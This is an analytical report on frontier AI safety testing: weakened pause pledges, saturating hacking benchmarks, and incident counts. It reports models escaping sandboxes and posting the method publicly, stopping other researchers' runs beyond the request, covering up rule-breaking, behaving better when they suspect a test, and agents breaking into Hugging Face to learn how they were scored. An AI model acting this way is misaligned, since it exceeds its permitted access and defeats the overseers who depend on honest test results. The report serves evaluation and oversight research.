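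They also describe a problem with any such pledge. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces an expensive pause, the company has reason not to declare it. This is a version of Goodhart's law. Because the company runs the test, interprets the result and bears the consequences of a bad one, tying a large penalty to the result may make the company less honest about it.

OpenAI's exception lets it adjust its safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its protections remain stronger than those of the other developers. Its framework still calls for a halt to development at the highest danger level. Google DeepMind's changes were broader. Stelling and colleagues found that it had also replaced some specific thresholds with vaguer ones. For AI research, the old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress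 as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while the new version gave no figure.

When companies define acceptable risk by comparison with each other, one careless release can raise the level of risk that all of them accept. If two companies each allow themselves to add as much risk as the other already poses, and one lowers its safeguards, the other may do the same without either breaking its framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues, conversely, that fixed limits would put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignored them. Both arguments suggest that companies will find it hard to keep a strict limit unless something binds their competitors too.

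The evidence on the four companies is uneven. Anthropic published its reasons, but the judgement on Meta rests mainly on the panel's reading of its documents. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's evidence on frameworks, so its findings are not fully independent of those of Stelling and colleagues. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks.

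Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. If so, the effect was not strong enough to protect the pause pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI changed theirs after the first AI Safety Index came out in late 2024, and Anthropic still had the highest grade after its change.

### Releases that never happened

Cases like these can't show how often safety measurements change decisions, because a release that a company quietly stops usually leaves no public record. Suppose a developer tests 20 models in a year and finds a serious problem in six. It retrains four of them before launch, cancels one and releases one with the problem. The tests changed five of the six decisions, but outsiders see only 19 releases, one with a known flaw, and could reasonably conclude that the tests had no effect.

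If OpenAI had caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o before launch, it would probably have adjusted the model and said nothing. The public knows about the problem because the release process failed. Similarly, OpenAI has promised to block launches over bad behaviour, but the public may never hear about the launches it blocks.

Mythos Preview is unusual because Anthropic announced it while initially withholding it from the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that its 244-page system card was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, says it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially withheld from public use entirely. His comparison covers only announced decisions, and companies may have shelved other models without telling anyone.

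The missing records can also make companies look more careful than they are. A developer that releases a model after a bad result and keeps the result private leaves no public evidence. Google is in this account partly because it published an unflattering comparison, and a less open company might have released a model with similar results unnoticed.

Companies also have more reason to announce that they withheld a model because it was too good at hacking than because it lied or flattered too much. Customers would take the first as a sign that the developer is ahead and the second as a sign that the product is bad. The public record will therefore tend to include decisions about dangerous capabilities and leave out decisions about ordinary harms, even if both are equally common.

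Anthropic's risk reports could fill part of this gap. The company has promised to publish them every three to six months, and to include models it uses only internally if they pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. The reports would not have to include a model it abandoned after a bad test and never used.

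## Whether safety testing keeps pace with capability

Anthropic could hold back Claude Mythos Preview because it had measured the model's hacking ability before release, whereas a company without a working test has no result to act on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. People who say that safety testing lags behind capability can mean several things. Testers may build a test only after models have the ability it measures. Tests may become too easy, or researchers may run them on old models. Results may also be less reliable because testers have too little time or because models can tell a test from ordinary use.

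### Hacking tests from 2024 to 2026

The dates are easiest to check for hacking, because developers have reported results on a series of tests. The table covers five of these tests that Anthropic has used. Most of the scores come from its system cards, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The November results come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the next version's card.

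| Test | What the model must do | Date of the test | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve puzzles from hacking contests | August 2024 | About 100% with repeated tries (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions | June 2025 | 83% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into working attacks | April 2026 | 98% (Mythos 5.1, September 2026) |
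| ExploitBench | Attack part of the Chrome browser, with credit for partial progress | May 2026 | "Essentially saturated" (Mythos 5.2, November 2026) |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | In Anthropic's cards from July 2026 | 341 of 869 (Mythos 5.2, November 2026) |

Cybench lasted about 18 months. Anthropic had already called it saturated in its card for Opus 4.6, according to the website AI World. CyberGym lasted just over a year. Anthropic left it out of the five hacking tests it reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and explained in the September card that it had retired CyberGym because it was saturated. The Firefox test and ExploitBench each reached their limits in about six months.

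The newer tests' shorter lives don't necessarily mean that testers are falling further behind, because those tests started closer to what models could already do. Anthropic built the Firefox test from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and Mythos Preview could already exploit them reliably when the test first appeared in a system card. In November 2026, another test, CVE Rediscovery, had little room left to measure further gains. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of its 1,829 known flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

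A test can stop being useful for comparing models well before scores reach 100%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists a CyberGym score of 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview scored 83%, a difference of about nine tasks out of 1,507, which chance could easily produce.

Part of a test can also saturate before the rest. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, a model tries to find flaws in open-source software and then exploit them. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 made some progress in 79.4%, 80.0% and 78.7% of trials, so the test no longer separates them on finding flaws. But Opus 5 took full control of the program on 4 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Mythos 5.1 on 17. A pass-or-fail score for finding flaws would not have shown that difference.

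Replacement tests now use real software instead of puzzles, and measure whether models can exploit flaws as well as find them. Tests on whole networks need a similar change. Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The UK AI Security Institute now expects that tests on undefended networks will no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and plans tests with active defenders.

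An old test can still be useful for evaluating a weaker model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (January 2026) used Cybench to help judge whether one of Amazon's smaller models could enable non-experts to find and exploit valuable flaws. A low score would be reassuring, but a perfect score doesn't show how dangerous a model is, so saturation is most serious for developers with the most capable models.

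### Whether tests arrive too late

Cybench and CyberGym both appeared before models could do most of their tasks. Tests of writing attacks came later in the development of that ability. While working with Mozilla, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this task a formal test, which was ready in time for Mythos Preview.

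According to Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, so they did not show how much better the released version of Mythos Preview was at writing attacks. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which could show the difference more clearly, came later. Anthropic had already restricted the model by then, but the delay made it harder for outsiders to check that decision.

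Testers have been slower to catch harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before. Anthropic gave its staff early versions of Mythos Preview without knowing how risky they were. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked another early version to stop a single test run, it stopped every researcher's runs of that kind.

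Anthropic's automated audits had not made the danger clear, because they were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers. The company improved the audits and added specific tests after seeing the behaviour. OpenAI had likewise added a launch test for sycophancy only after withdrawing the GPT-4o update.

Testers can prepare tests for hacking years in advance because people already know what hacking involves. They are more likely to be late in testing for a behaviour that appears only when a model can work alone for hours. A published benchmark can't pressure developers to address a harm that its builders haven't thought of.

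### Research on outdated models

A good test may still describe a model that few people use. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far academic research on AI lags behind the best available models. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. They used an AI model to identify 18,574 of these that had tested a named language model in an applied field such as medicine, law, coding or education.

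For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the most capable model tested with the most capable one on the market at the time of testing. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150, Claude Opus 4.5 149.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 142.0. The index covered the models in 12,668 of the papers.

More than four-fifths of the papers tested a model that was behind the best available. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, a wider gap than the 7.9 points between the two Claude models, and the gap grew by about four points a year. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common choice in early 2026.

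The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed date of testing. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave this date, so they assumed that testing for the rest took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, it was 3.52. There is a gap under every assumption, but it could be a third of the headline figure.

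These papers mostly measure how well AI does a job, so the audit is only indirect evidence about safety tests. An old model may be less dangerous than a new one because it knows less, or easier to attack because its safeguards are weaker, so its safety score could understate or overstate the risk from newer models. Readers may also miss the problem, since about half of the papers' abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the test date and the exact model version.

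Published results on AI hacking ability can quickly become outdated. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), a paper from May, cites an AI agent that succeeded on 30% of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on real software flaws. The August comparison of Indian models lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 93%. The test conditions may have differed, so better models may not account for all of the difference. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) found that giving a model tools and letting it work as an agent improved results in hacking contests more than moving to the next generation of models did.

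Testers who work with developers before a release can have a milder version of the same problem. Some early evaluations of Mythos Preview used an internal version much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

### Less time to test

The best-known evidence of shorter testing comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some recent models, compared with several months in the past and about six months for GPT-4. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the process, and OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. One report about one company can't establish an industry trend, and shorter testing may not mean less testing, because automated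 tests can do in a day what once took people weeks.

However, automation doesn't replace time spent watching people use a model. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that it had somewhat weaker evidence on the alignment of Mythos 5.1 than on that of Mythos 5 because its staff had used the newer model less, but said this did not significantly change its overall confidence. It released the next version about ten weeks later.

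This limitation is serious when the behaviour is rare. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found clear attempts by Mythos Preview to cover up rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, all by earlier versions of the model. *Overview*, the online summary of the system card, says the company's behavioural audit covered 2,300 sessions. A random sample of that size would have less than one chance in 400 of including a behaviour that occurred once in a million sessions. Testers improve those odds by choosing situations likely to make a model misbehave, but they have to guess which situations those are.

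Outside testers have less access to a model than the developer's staff do. Mowshowitz suspected, from METR's description of its work on Mythos 5.2, that METR had been able to run few tests. METR still concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Testers can detect a large improvement in a short evaluation more easily than they can rule out a rare danger.

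### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it can tell it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test and generally behaved "unusually well" afterwards, according to the system card quoted in *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy* (2025). Anthropic added that earlier models might also have recognised that the scenarios were fictional.

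Later models showed more signs of recognising tests. Anthropic's audit found that Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, often without saying so. It commented on tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a page on the same site as *Overview*, attributes the rise mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. Anthropic reported significantly more such comments from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* (2026), a Macedonian news report, Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it expects the problem to grow.

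The effect of test recognition on a safety score depends on how often a model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves as often as it would in real use. If it recognises 29% of the tests, its real rate of misbehaviour is about 1.4 times the measured rate. If it recognises 95%, the real rate is 20 times as high. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that clear cases appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios, where an error of that size would matter most.

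Anthropic tested its models for escapes from a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain a program. It gave them more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Mythos 5.2 expressed more suspicion than its predecessors, so some of the fall in escapes could be because it behaved better when it suspected a test. This would explain the whole difference from Mythos 5.1 only if Mythos 5.2 had recognised about 85% more of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in them. Opus 5.5 escaped in 3.3% of scenarios while expressing less suspicion, which suggests that Anthropic did reduce the behaviour. This is a good example of a company measuring a harm and then improving, although Anthropic had seen real incidents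 by then and may have acted on those.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning or its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Reading the reasoning is becoming less reliable. Of the models Anthropic had tested, Mythos 5.1 was among the best at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Recognising a test doesn't have to involve deception, though, since noticing an ethical test may simply remind a model of its principles.

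### Agents that left the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

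This was a failure of the test environment. A hacking test has to give agents a realistic target and keep them away from everything else, and more capable agents are better at finding ways out. The failure also undermined the results. If agents can share information or learn the scoring rules, their scores no longer measure what each could do alone. A company that wants more realistic tests therefore has to spend more on containment.

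Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own in which models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In response, it raised its published estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic kept the higher rating in its September card and still released Fable 5.1.

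### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. This 55% rise is weak evidence that AI systems became less safe, although one might expect fewer accidents if safety testing were keeping up.

The incident count depends on how much people use AI. If use had doubled in 2025 and incidents per use had fallen by about 22%, the total would still have risen by 55%. A better measure would divide incidents by use, but nobody has a reliable count of every use of AI.

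The number of recorded incidents also depends on reporting. Human editors review each submission to the database, which favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD runs a separate monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in several languages, and it counted 435 in January 2026. Both counts have risen sharply, so one database's methods are unlikely to explain the whole increase. But both rely heavily on journalists, who now write about AI more often.

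Many incidents also have little to do with the tests that developers run. For example, after the American retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy in 2025, criminals used AI to build fake versions of its website, a crime that a chatbot's attack success rate would not have predicted. The database also includes a case much closer to safety testing, in which xAI's Grok praised Hitler shortly after the company relaxed its filters.

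In a survey of organisations, the share reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This rise could have happened without the systems becoming more dangerous, if organisations became better at noticing incidents or gave AI more work.

### Capability tests go out of date too

The dates for hacking tests are weaker evidence that safety lags behind capability than they seem, because hacking tests measure capability. Cybench saturated because models got better at hacking. Ordinary performance benchmarks also become less useful over time. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, had lost its value, and Artificial Analysis removed questions from its hallucination test because they had become too easy.

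A developer can advertise a top score on a coding benchmark and move on to a harder one, but a top score on a dangerous-capability evaluation removes one way to show that the model is safe to release. The developer then has to rely more on judgement, as Anthropic has done in assessing whether its models can automate AI research. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the tests for this ability were fully saturated and that he saw no sign of replacements.

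In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace of its AI research, a threshold in its safety framework. A few days earlier, according to Mowshowitz, METR had estimated that a more advanced internal model was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.88, with a plausible range of 1.62 to 2.28. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. METR's estimate was too close to the threshold to settle the decision.

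Tests of safeguards can saturate because the safeguards work. Fable 5.1's filters caught essentially every harmful example in one of Anthropic's hacking tests. That result can't show whether the next version improves, but it is still good news about the requests the test covers.

AI also helps testers catch up. Anthropic uses one model to attack another's safeguards. The attacker can make up to 400 calls, and it can go back and try a new approach whenever a filter blocks it. The company uses similar attacks to create training examples for its filters. Opus 4.6 found the crashes used in the Firefox test, and an AI agent wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience. Work that once limited the size of a benchmark, such as writing questions and marking answers, has become much cheaper.

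Automated tests can be cheaper without being more trustworthy. In Anthropic's runs of ExploitGym, the model under test also judged whether its own successful attacks had used the intended flaw. The benchmark's creators had checked this kind of judging against expert reviews, but a model could still make the same mistakes in both roles. Automated testers also need a person to decide which harms to look for, and the early incidents with Mythos Preview involved behaviour that Anthropic's automated audits had not been built to reproduce.
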